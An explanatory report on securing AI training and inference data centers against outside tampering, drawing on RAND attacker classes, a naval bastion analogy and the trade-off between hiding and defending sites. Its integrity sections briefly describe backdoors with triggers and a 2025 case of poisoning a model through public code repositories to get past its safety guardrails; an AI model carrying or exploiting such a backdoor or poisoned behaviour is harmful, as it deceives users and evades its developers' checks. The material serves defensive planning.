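# Protecting restricted AI compute and deployment environments from external tampering

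## What is a restricted AI environment, and what counts as tampering from outside?

A restricted AI environment is a set of buildings, machines and connections that an organization uses to train or run artificial intelligence, open only to authorized people, code and data. It is usually a data center full of specialized chips. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data. It produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and changing them can change how it behaves.

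Some sites do only one of these jobs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built facility for running trained models, with little connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. (RAND is a non-profit American research organization, and much of the vocabulary of this subject comes from its reports.) Other sites train new models, and these attract attackers because they concentrate so much value in one place: the machines, the weights, the training data and the developer's unpublished algorithms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats them as a distinct class of infrastructure for this reason.

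Tampering means changing or disrupting hardware, software, data, weights or service without authorization. Theft is different because the thief copies the original without changing it. Tampering comes from outside when a foreign state, a criminal group or a rival company is behind it, even if that party works through an employee it has recruited.

### The four zones of an AI data center

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), an initial public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of such a site into four zones, a scheme adapted from supercomputing centers.

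The computing zone holds the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for training and inference. Fast links connect the chips within and between racks so that a very large number of chips can work as one machine. The data storage zone holds raw data, processed data and saved models. The access zone connects the site to the outside world. Users and administrators log in there, a gateway receives requests for the model, and dedicated machines move data sets in and out. Administrators use the management zone to configure the equipment, schedule jobs and watch the logs for anything unusual.

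Most training data comes from outside the environment, enters through the access zone, and goes into storage as raw files. Software in the computing zone then turns it into tokens, the small units that a model processes, and feeds them to the training run in large batches.

Training produces the weights in the computing zone. During training, the accelerators keep the weights in fast memory in the same package as the chip, and the system periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. For inference, the system loads the weights from storage into the accelerators' memory, and the chips must often read them again for each token of output. A user's request passes through the gateway to a server in the computing zone, which generates a response. Operators often have to log both the request and the response.

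The weights are therefore held in both storage and accelerator memory, and material from outsiders passes through accelerator memory all day. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected them to give up the practice.

The four zones exclude the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the staff and the operational technology (the control systems that run power and cooling), all of which Guo and Tomlinson assign to a companion effort. Several ways into a data center start in these excluded areas.

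### Copying, altering, stopping

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies three standard security aims to AI: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping sensitive information from people who have no right to it. Stealing a model's weights breaches it. Integrity means that models, data and infrastructure stay authentic and uncorrupted. An attacker can breach it by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. Availability means that the system works when its owner needs it. An attacker can breach it by flooding a data center with traffic until the service stops. Tampering attacks integrity and availability without necessarily breaching confidentiality, because a saboteur doesn't have to steal anything.

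Three acts against the same model show how much these harms differ. In the first, an intruder copies the weights. The owner still has them, the service runs as before, and the theft may go unnoticed. But the owner has permanently lost control of the model. Whoever holds the copy can run it without monitoring and, as Thiergart points out, can remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

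Limits on outgoing traffic can help prevent an intruder from copying a model's weights, but not from altering them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) observed that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. An alteration can be small and doesn't require moving any data out of the facility, and it leaves people using a model that differs from the one its developers tested. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which deliberately induced memory errors in graphics chips manipulated models and badly reduced their accuracy.

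Banerjee and Aarne classify attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal. Model sabotage makes the model worse, for instance less capable or more wasteful of computing power, and ordinary performance checks have a fair chance of revealing it. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker's ends. Standard evaluations will probably catch a crude political slant, but they may miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

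An intruder who cuts the power during a training run stops the computation without reading or changing any weights. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the failure of one machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks, which is why operators save checkpoints and resume from the latest one. After a brief outage, they lose the work done since that checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. If the intruder damages the power or cooling plant itself, the delay lasts as long as the repair.

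Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives already protect availability, because an outage loses a company revenue and customers. That argument is stronger for accidental faults than for deliberate attacks, since revenue gives a company more reason to prepare for a failed disk than for a state that wants it to fall behind. Thiergart worries that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, progress might compound so quickly that a developer who loses days, weeks or months (how long is unknown) never catches up. Rivals would then have a strong motive to cause the delay. Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are unlikely to spend heavily on sabotaging models at current levels of capability, but they find it plausible that this will change as AI becomes central to weapons. There is little evidence for either forecast of attackers' motives.

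Tampering can also look like ordinary hardware failure. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Some chips have manufacturing defects that make them return wrong answers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. A patient saboteur could hide among such failures, so an owner who wants to detect sabotage has to know the normal failure rate fairly precisely.

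### How strong an attacker?

No site can defend itself against everybody, so planners need a way to state whom they have in mind. RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that most of the field now uses. It has five classes of attacker, or "operational capacities" (OC1 to OC5), and each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). The classes measure the size of an operation, whoever mounts it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come to this:

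| Attacker class | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
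| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less money | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, with skills from hacking to espionage and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
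| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest powers | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The assurance is weaker at higher security levels. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, while at SL5 one can only plausibly claim that the system thwarts most of them. The most capable attacks are also rarer. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A site's owner therefore needs to consider, among other things, whether the site is important enough to be one of those targets.

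A billion dollars is the most an OC5 operation might spend, not the price of each break-in. RAND notes that a state develops its tools once and uses them many times, so attacking one more target costs much less than building the capability.

A more serious limit for this subject is that RAND built the scale for the theft of weights and put integrity and availability outside its scope. Its catalogue of 38 attack methods omits the poisoning of training data, for example, because poisoning is less likely to be part of a theft. Meeting SL4 is therefore better evidence that a site can resist theft than that it can resist sabotage, although many of the same measures (guards, vetting, tight control over who can access the weights) hinder both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now call the levels "weight security levels" to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research secrets. Banerjee and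 Aarne complain that nobody has yet drawn up an equivalent for integrity.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft standard for the top security level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data center operators. The draft adopts RAND's strongest attacker, an operation comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by a state's infrastructure and by access the state has built up over decades. But it aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it covers research software, inputs that someone could use to poison a model, and outputs that someone could use to imitate it, as well as the weights. It is meant mainly for a site run by a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart,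 Tzfati and colleagues expect hostile states to want either to acquire that capability or to stop a rival from having it, and the second motive leads to tampering. In the draft, protected information stays inside Red Zones, and the machines with direct access to weights sit in Weight Enclaves, the innermost part of the network. The same boundaries limit what an AI system inside can reach.

Experts disagree about whether SL5 is achievable. Some of those RAND consulted for its 2024 report thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that year that SL5 was not yet achievable. The 2026 inference design comes with a more hopeful claim, that builders could construct an SL5 facility today from proven technology. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because RAND was especially pessimistic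 about internet-connected systems that rely on off-the-shelf products, and the 2026 design removes most of the connectivity.

### The ways in

An outsider can interfere with a restricted environment by seven routes.

- The door. People can enter a site without permission, and RAND's list of physical methods runs from evading the access controls to armed break-in and military takeover.
- The network. Every connection that lets in users, data or administrators can also let in an attacker. Developers who train one model across several data centers add long-distance links, which an attacker can try to intercept.
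- The chip. Processors and servers contain firmware, low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. Malicious code at that depth can survive a complete reinstallation of everything above it.
- The delivery. Hardware, software and data all come from suppliers, and someone can corrupt them before they arrive. By Banerjee and Aarne's account, a lone security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" did this to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. He put text in public code repositories, the model learned from it, and users could then get past its safety guardrails.
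- The recruited employee. An outsider can bribe or blackmail someone who already has access, or get a candidate of its own hired. The experts in RAND's 2024 study, who disagreed about much else, generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.
- The air. A drone or a missile can damage a building without anyone crossing the fence. Air attack does not appear among RAND's 38 methods, understandably enough, since wrecking a data center is no way to steal from it.
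- The power line. Accelerators need electricity and cooling without interruption, and Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on the systems that supply them as a form of denial of service.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect an attacker to combine several of these methods, in sequence or in parallel. For example, a recruited technician might provide access to a network that has no outside connection. Each method can also work on its own. RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence against theft does not make up for a gap in another, and this applies at least as well to tampering.

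## What is a protected operating area in military practice?

A protected operating area is an area that a force defends so that its own units can work inside it. The defenses make the area hard to enter, even for an enemy who knows exactly where it is. Navies call such an area at sea a bastion. Friendly shore usually encloses part of the water, mines close some of the approaches, acoustic sensors help detect intruders, and ships, submarines and aircraft patrol the rest.

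The Soviet Union provides the fullest example. From the 1970s, it kept missile submarines in two bastions, the Barents Sea (north of Norway and north-western Russia) and the Sea of Okhotsk (on its Pacific coast). The case is relevant to AI sites because the Soviet Union put very valuable assets in a known place and expected the world's strongest navy to attack them.

### The Soviet bastions

A ballistic missile submarine can fire nuclear missiles from under water, so a country that keeps some of these boats safe can still strike back after losing its missiles on land. Missiles on the early Soviet Yankee-class submarines could not reach the United States from Soviet waters, so the boats had to sail past Western forces to stations in the Atlantic and Pacific. They were noisy, and Breemer (1989), in *The Soviet Navy's SSBN Bastions*, judged that they had little chance of making the trip undetected.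 *Soviet Naval Policy and Programs* (US State Department Office of the Historian, 1974), a declassified intelligence estimate, put only five Soviet missile submarines on station at a time. Most of the others held ready would have needed a week to ten days to get there.

The journey became unnecessary in 1973, when the first Delta-class submarine entered service with the SS-N-8, the Soviet navy's first missile of intercontinental range. Dismukes (2020), in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, dates the bastions to that year. Breemer cites US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's 1977 explanation that the new boats could cover major American targets from as far away as the Barents Sea, spend more time on station because their ports were near, and enjoy some sanctuary from Western submarine hunters. Missile ranges kept growing, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* gave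 a range of 8,300 kilometres for the missile then being tested for the Typhoon class.

Much of the protection came from geography. The Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners and their supporters, published a detailed study of both seas around 1990. The main passages into the Barents Sea are less than 400 metres deep and lie within easy reach of Soviet territory. The Sea of Okhotsk is harder to enter because Sakhalin, Hokkaido, the Kuril Islands and the Kamchatka peninsula enclose it. Some straits between the Kurils are about 1,600 metres deep, but they are narrow. Ice covers much of both seas in winter, and airfields surround them.

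In the layered defence the study described, minefields in the passages would sink some intruders, warn of others, and steer the rest into areas where aircraft, ships and submarines would hunt them. Mines don't normally distinguish friend from enemy, but during the Second World War the US Army laid minefields off American harbours that operators on shore could control, so that known friendly ships could pass. Similar fields in the Barents Sea would have let Soviet submarines move at will while stopping American ones. If these defences failed, the missile submarines could retreat into fjords and undersea troughs, whose sides might shield them from sonar.

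Guarding on this scale required many ships and aircraft. By the American count of 1982, the Soviet Union had 62 modern missile submarines to protect. Breemer quotes 1988 testimony by the US director of naval intelligence, who expected the task to take virtually all the available surface warships and combat aircraft of the two fleets concerned, and about 75 per cent of their available attack submarines (the kind that hunt ships and other submarines). An essay from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) put the figure at up to two-thirds of the Soviet Union's general-purpose naval forces. The essay presented this as an opportunity, since a fleet committed to defence north of Iceland could do little harm anywhere else. The Naval Submarine League was less sure that the bastions would tie up so much of the fleet, because the best attack submarines would be free to go on the offensive if aircraft and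 surface ships guarded the bastions well enough.

The Soviet Union never announced a bastion strategy. In 1989 Breemer called it "strictly a Western construct", which analysts had inferred from Soviet writings, ships and exercises, and noted that they disagreed about the reason for it. Some thought Moscow wanted a nuclear reserve for bargaining during a war. Others attributed it to noisy boats and poor crews, or to a navy that needed a mission to justify its large ships. The explanations lead to different predictions. If noise was the reason, quieter submarines should have gone out into the oceans, but as far as outsiders could tell, the very quiet Typhoons did not.

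Dismukes, who had thirty more years of evidence, writes that nothing to emerge since the Soviet collapse has cast doubt on the 1982 American estimate that defending missile submarines was the top priority of the rest of the fleet. He is not a neutral witness, because he directed a research group that argued for this reading in the 1970s while naval intelligence ignored it. Still, the existence of the bastions now looks well established, though the motive for them looks less certain. Russia still uses the northern bastion. *Russia deploys two thirds of its nuclear submarine force in Arctic*, a 2026 trade-press article from Army Recognition, places its patrols there mainly in the Barents Sea and under the Arctic ice.

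### Patrolling unseen instead

The US Navy protected its own missile submarines by sending them into the open ocean and keeping them quiet. Another article from the Naval Submarine League explains that a nuclear submarine running deep and slow makes very little noise, and that it doesn't have to do anything that would give it away while it waits for an order to fire. It needs few guards, but its safety depends on nobody finding it.

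American intelligence analysts reported in 1982 that Soviet writers often cited the two world wars as proof that submarines could not survive by hiding alone and needed other forces to protect them.

In practice the bastion combined the two methods. The enemy knew which sea to search, but the submarine kept moving, under ice or along seabed troughs, and its position stayed secret. Breemer noted that in peacetime most of the boats were tied up in a few crowded harbours, about the worst place for them in a surprise attack.

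### How the US Navy planned to get in

In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, published an account of its Maritime Strategy. American attack submarines would enter the bastions while a war was still non-nuclear and put the missile submarines at risk. According to Dismukes, the purpose was to pressure the Soviet leadership, which might end the war on better terms for the West if its nuclear reserve was in danger. Rear Admiral Michael McDevitt, who helped to implement the strategy, later said the plan was to sink the submarines and so eliminate or greatly reduce the reserve. He called this plan "strategically dangerous" in the CIMSEC interview *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*.

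John Lehman, then Navy Secretary, rejected waiting behind a passive line between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. His essay, reprinted in *U.S. Naval Strategy in the 1980s* (2008), described a 1985 exercise in which about 155 ships from the United States and its allies practised fighting their way across the Atlantic to the Norwegian Sea. The Naval Submarine League thought that Soviet defences would keep American surface ships and aircraft out of the bastions, which lay farther on, so attack submarines would have to operate there alone among the mines.

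Critics at the time thought the plan reckless. Interviewed by Filipoff in *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, the political scientist Barry Posen recalled that sending aircraft carriers north to bomb Soviet bases had seemed "absurdly risky" for such small gains. He also worried about nuclear escalation if submarines began to sink the Soviet reserve. Dismukes sees no case for such attacks today. He argues that they would bring no clear strategic gain and that, if they succeeded, Russia would almost certainly fire nuclear weapons at the attacking submarines.

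No war ever tested the bastions. Breemer was certain that a Western campaign would have sunk some of the missile submarines but thought nobody could say how many. The one piece of peacetime evidence is from March 1993, when the American attack submarine *Grayling* accidentally collided with a Russian missile submarine in the Barents Sea. At least one intruder had therefore reached a submarine that the bastion was meant to protect, though in wartime it would have had to get past mines and patrols that were free to attack it.

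### Boundaries inside boundaries on land

Armies and air forces protect their bases with nested lines. US joint doctrine distinguishes a base's perimeter, the line its guards hold, from its boundary, which the commander may draw farther out to include ground the defenders need to control. The US Air Force adds a base security zone, the area outside the perimeter from which an attacker could hit the base with mortars, rockets or shoulder-fired missiles. Much of that ground usually belongs to somebody else, so the commander has to arrange patrols there with the host country or neighbouring units.

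US Department of Defense rules for nuclear weapons require nested security areas. An exclusion area immediately surrounds the weapons, and its boundaries are normally the walls, floor and ceiling of the structure that holds them. Anyone inside it has access to a weapon unless a further measure prevents it. A limited area surrounds one or more exclusion areas and extends out to the perimeter barrier. Guards check people again as they move inward. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

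The SL5 draft standard nests its Weight Enclaves in much the same way, and for the same reason as the nuclear rules. Fewer people have a legitimate reason to be close to the asset, so someone who doesn't belong there is easier to notice.

### Keeping others out is not the same as being able to work

Area denial means keeping an enemy from using an area, whether or not one can use it oneself. For example, a minefield that nobody can switch off denies a strait to both sides. Sea control is more demanding. Dismukes defines it as the ability to use the sea when, where and for the purposes one wants.

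The Soviet navy sought control of the waters next to the Soviet Union and denial in more distant waters from which an enemy could still strike, according to the CIA's *Soviet Navy Intelligence and Analysis During the Cold War*. American analysts in 1982 put the outer edge of the denial zone at about 2,000 kilometres from Soviet territory. Soviet surface ships were not expected to last long there. The outer zone was meant to keep Western forces at a distance, while the missile submarines operated in the inner one.

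An AI developer needs something like control, while a saboteur may need only denial, which gives the attacker an advantage. The developer could deny its network to every outside intruder by disconnecting it, but a site that serves users would then be useless. A saboteur can delay a rival's training run without holding the building, by stopping the owner from working for long enough.

### Five conditions, and how far an AI site meets them

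The bastion and the guarded base share five conditions: a boundary, a means of detecting intruders beyond it, barriers to delay them, a force able to respond, and freedom to work inside. Detection, delay and response depend on one another. A barrier is useful only if it delays intruders, after the alarm, for longer than the responders take to arrive.

| Condition | Soviet bastion | Nuclear weapons on a land base | AI site |
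|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Coasts, islands and straits | Perimeter, limited area, exclusion area | Fence, building and network edge |
| Detection beyond it | Sensors and patrols in the approaches | Watch over the ground outside the fence | Cameras and network monitoring, with little view past the property line |
| Barriers that buy time | Mines, ice and shallow passages | Fences, vaults and locks | Doors, locked equipment, encryption and limits on traffic |
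| Force able to respond | Most of two fleets | Armed guards and reinforcements | Security staff, then police or the military |
| Freedom to work inside | Submarines move at will | Crews maintain the weapons in pairs | Training and inference continue |

Data centers resemble sea bastions in some ways but differ in several others, most obviously because a data center can't move. The Naval Submarine League observed that fixed defences have a poor record on land: German armour overcame the Maginot Line, Japanese troops took Singapore from the landward side, and American forces bypassed Japan's island fortresses. It expected sea bastions to do better because the targets inside them could move. As a partial counterexample, Breemer thought the Soviet Union's land-based missile fields were safer than its submarines, because in 1989 no non-nuclear force could destroy them. Distance and hardening can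 evidently make up for a fixed position, but a data center is harder to harden than a missile silo because it is much larger and must release heat continuously. A developer can still move the work by keeping checkpoints at a second site and resuming training there, though it must then protect each extra copy of the weights from theft.

A data center also depends more on outside supply than a nuclear submarine, which makes its own power and can wait for weeks with almost no outside contact. A data center usually gets its electricity from a public grid and communicates through cables that cross land its owner doesn't control. An attacker can cut either one without coming near the fence. The owner can keep generators and fuel on site, or persuade someone to guard the lines, but the area that needs protecting is still larger than the property.

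A bastion also differs from an AI site in the traffic it admits. It lets in a short list of vessels that the defender knows in advance, and an operator on shore can make the minefield safe for them. An AI site has no such list for its training data or its users' requests, and checking who sent a file does not show that its contents are harmless. The naval comparison fits the sealed inference center in RAND's 2026 design much better than it fits a site that trains new models on fresh data.

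The bastion also offers little guidance on employees recruited by an adversary. Mines and patrols keep outsiders out, but a technician with a valid badge is allowed past the equivalent defenses. The nuclear rules are a better model here because they assume that any one authorized person might be a threat.

The most serious gap is the lack of a force able to respond. The Soviet Union was a state with a fleet, so it could place warships, aircraft and mines well outside its boundary. Most AI data centers belong to companies, which can hire guards, even armed ones, but have no right to patrol their neighbours' land and, in most places, no right to shoot down a drone. A company's own staff can detect an attack only when it is close, and against a military unit they can do little more than delay it and call for help. The company depends on a government to detect distant threats and to provide a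 force that could win a fight. The Soviet fleets show how much of its strength a government may have to commit to guarding a few assets it considers vital.

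## Can an AI site be hidden instead of defended?

Because it takes so much force to guard a known place, a developer might prefer that attackers never find the site at all. Concealment lowers the chance that an attacker finds the target. Defence lowers the chance that an attack on a target the attacker has found succeeds. For an attacker who strikes whatever it finds, the overall risk is the product of the two:

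P(successful attack) = P(attacker finds the site) × P(attack succeeds once the attacker has found it)

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how the two chances interact.

| Site | Chance of being found | Chance that an attack then succeeds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and weak | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Known and strong | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Hidden and weak, after the location leaks | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
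| Known and strong, after the same leak | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The known site is safer here, but with the same defences, the hidden site would be the better choice if its chance of discovery were below about 0.11 (0.10 divided by 0.9). Regardless of the exact numbers, a leak of the address would remove nearly all of the hidden site's protection at once. It would not weaken the known site, because its owner already assumed that attackers knew the address.

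A leak also can't be undone, because a data center can't move. The chance of a leak grows with time. A site with a 5 per cent chance of a leak each year has a 23 per cent chance of at least one within five years and a 40 per cent chance within ten.

The risk to a site that is both hidden and defended can't be found by multiplying the better number from each site (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), because the two chances aren't independent. Guards, fences and cameras make a building easier to notice. Secrecy can also weaken the defence, because an owner who wants no attention can't easily ask the police to patrol the road or rehearse an emergency with the local fire service. If the guards raise the chance of discovery to 0.6 and secrecy raises the chance of a successful attack to 0.2, the risk is 0.12, slightly worse than that of the site that never tried to hide. The attackers who find a well-hidden site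 are also likely to be more capable than average, and so more likely to get past its defences.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a large AI cluster on the seabed. It notes that exclusion zones, decoys and limits on fishing boats would themselves arouse suspicion.

Russia's Digital Development Ministry recommended both hiding and defending data centers in October 2026, after Ukrainian drones had struck several of them in Russia. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*, the guidelines ask operators of existing sites to make them less visible from the air and surround them with layered defenses. Some operators had already begun installing anti-drone netting, as The Insider's *Russian government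 urges strategic data centers to move underground* reports. Netting may stop a drone, but it also shows that someone considers the building a target, though this hardly matters if the enemy has already located the site.

### How visible a large AI site is

The largest AI sites are about as easy to find as a power station. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, and those used to train leading models can be far larger. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, was first conceived as a campus of ten square miles.

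Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, publishes estimates of how much power named sites can supply to their computing hardware. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the New Carlisle site, which Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic share, first in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 followed at about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

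Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers made these estimates, mostly from public material. They first learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, databases or social media, which often give only a county or town. Then they search satellite images for the site. For example, a newspaper report of Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, led them to a large area of freshly cleared land, and they confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

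Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup diesel generators along the building, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The cooling is especially hard to hide because nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat.

It also reveals the size of the site. Epoch's researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. They then apply a simple formula:

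Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. This almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit document. When they know how many chips a site holds, they multiply that number by the power each chip's server needs. This method is more reliable, but they can use it less often.

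Permits reveal much of the rest. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air quality permit, and the application may give the number of generators, the owner, the address and even blueprints. An American developer can't keep a large site out of the public record just by declining to talk about it, though other countries publish less.

Epoch reckons that about 80 per cent of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some mistakes have been larger. The researchers once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for the Fairwater site because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings show no obvious fans from above, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. But an attacker who wants to stop a site needs its location far more than its exact power draw.

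Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026 (uncertainty range 30 to 79 per cent). Epoch concentrates on large sites opened since 2024, so the rest is not necessarily hidden. A state would also have spies, its own satellites and perhaps access to a grid operator's records. Even a company can buy some of this knowledge from SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose model of data center activity relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

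Leading AI training sites are getting harder to hide as they grow. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest known AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Building underground would remove some of the visual evidence and add protection. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, said that underground construction in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the price of building on the surface, and takes over three years (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Hall has a commercial interest, but little reason to exaggerate the price. An underground site must still get rid of heat and bring in electricity, and hundreds of builders will know it exists.

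### Smaller sites and ordinary buildings

Concealment is more promising at small scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors might find undeclared AI chips under an international agreement. An attacker looking for a target faces much the same task. The paper measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

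| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The threshold comes from a single study, in which image-recognition software identified every larger data center in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than the software did. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger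 one to be difficult to conceal.

The best disguise may be an ordinary industrial building. Teague and colleagues rate it well above a seabed site because chips can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go without attracting notice. An underwater cluster would need special ships to lay its cables, and repair vessels would keep returning because large clusters break down often. Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

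Inference suits small sites better than training does. Each copy of a model can answer requests on its own, so a developer could spread copies over many unmarked buildings, receive requests at a public gateway elsewhere and forward them. Training has usually needed all its chips close together. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes growing success in spreading training over many smaller clusters, which would make training sites harder to detect too.

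How much dispersal helps depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a developer has ten hidden inference sites and an attacker has an independent 0.2 chance of finding each one (again an invented figure). The attacker then has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one site, but on average will find only two. Finding two is not enough to shut the service down, because the other eight are still running. A thief, however, needs only one copy of the weights and will probably find one. A saboteur who alters a copy harms the users of that site, at least until the developer compares it with the others. So dispersal protects availability but makes theft easier, unless each small site is as well defended as a large one.

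Dispersal also increases the number of people who know about at least one site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and the records of data center suppliers could expose hidden clusters even when each one is small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds spies and accidental leaks. An attacker can recruit the same kinds of people, and one supplier's delivery list might reveal all ten addresses at once. The chances of finding each site are then not independent, and the attacker may find none or all of them.

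A disguise can also attract attacks meant for something else. In October 2026, drones reportedly hit a data center in Sasovo belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. It stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry, and the Kyiv Independent could not establish whether the target was the data center, the plant or both (*Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*). The data center was not secret, since the regional governor had publicly described it in 2022 as housing tens of thousands of servers.

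### Kerckhoffs's principle

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change, should have to stay secret. An army can't keep a cipher machine secret for long if thousands of clerks use it. The army can replace a stolen key in a day, but replacing the machine takes years.

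By this standard, a data center's location is a poor secret to rely on, because many people learn it and the owner can't change it. Passwords, encryption keys and staff badge codes are much better secrets, because the owner can replace them after a leak. An owner who follows Kerckhoffs would therefore design the defences assuming that the attacker has the address, the floor plan and the names of the equipment suppliers.

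Kerckhoffs did not argue for publishing everything, however, and extra secrecy is more useful for physical defences than for ciphers. A good cipher with a long enough key can withstand any amount of computing power an attacker could realistically assemble, while fences and doors only delay an attacker. An attacker who must first discover which room holds the servers, or when the guards change, needs more time and has to take more risks.

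American bases in the Middle East show how much there is to keep secret even after a site's location is public. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public information, found that Google Maps labelled headquarters and pilots' sleeping quarters, and that reviews, many by soldiers, included photographs taken inside. In The World's *How Google Maps leaves US service members exposed* (2026), the Bellingcat researcher Sebastian Vandermeersch explained that such details, including when people are likely to be eating or in the gym, help an enemy choose where and when to strike. An Iranian missile attack on an air base in Jordan destroyed more than a dozen accommodation buildings and killed three American service members. Vandermeersch didn't claim that the attackers depended on Google Maps, and said it was certainly not their only source, so the case doesn't show how many lives secrecy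 would have saved.

A site's schedule is rather like a cryptographic key, since the owner can change the guards' shifts or the delivery times whenever they leak. Moving the server hall or the main transformer is slow and expensive, so the layout is more like the cipher machine that Kerckhoffs said should remain secure even in enemy hands. Keeping the layout secret is worthwhile, but the site should still be safe if the layout leaks.

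Hiding information that is already public helps much less. On the day of the Sasovo fire, journalists noticed that Yandex had blurred all four of its cloud data centers on its own maps, as RBC-Ukraine's *Yandex Hid Data Centers in Four Russian Regions on Its Maps* reported in Ukrainian. Nobody outside the company knows when it blurred them. Yandex controls only its own maps, and UA.News' *Satellite images have captured damage to Yandex's data center in Russia* soon showed the burnt roof in pictures from Planet Labs, an American satellite company.

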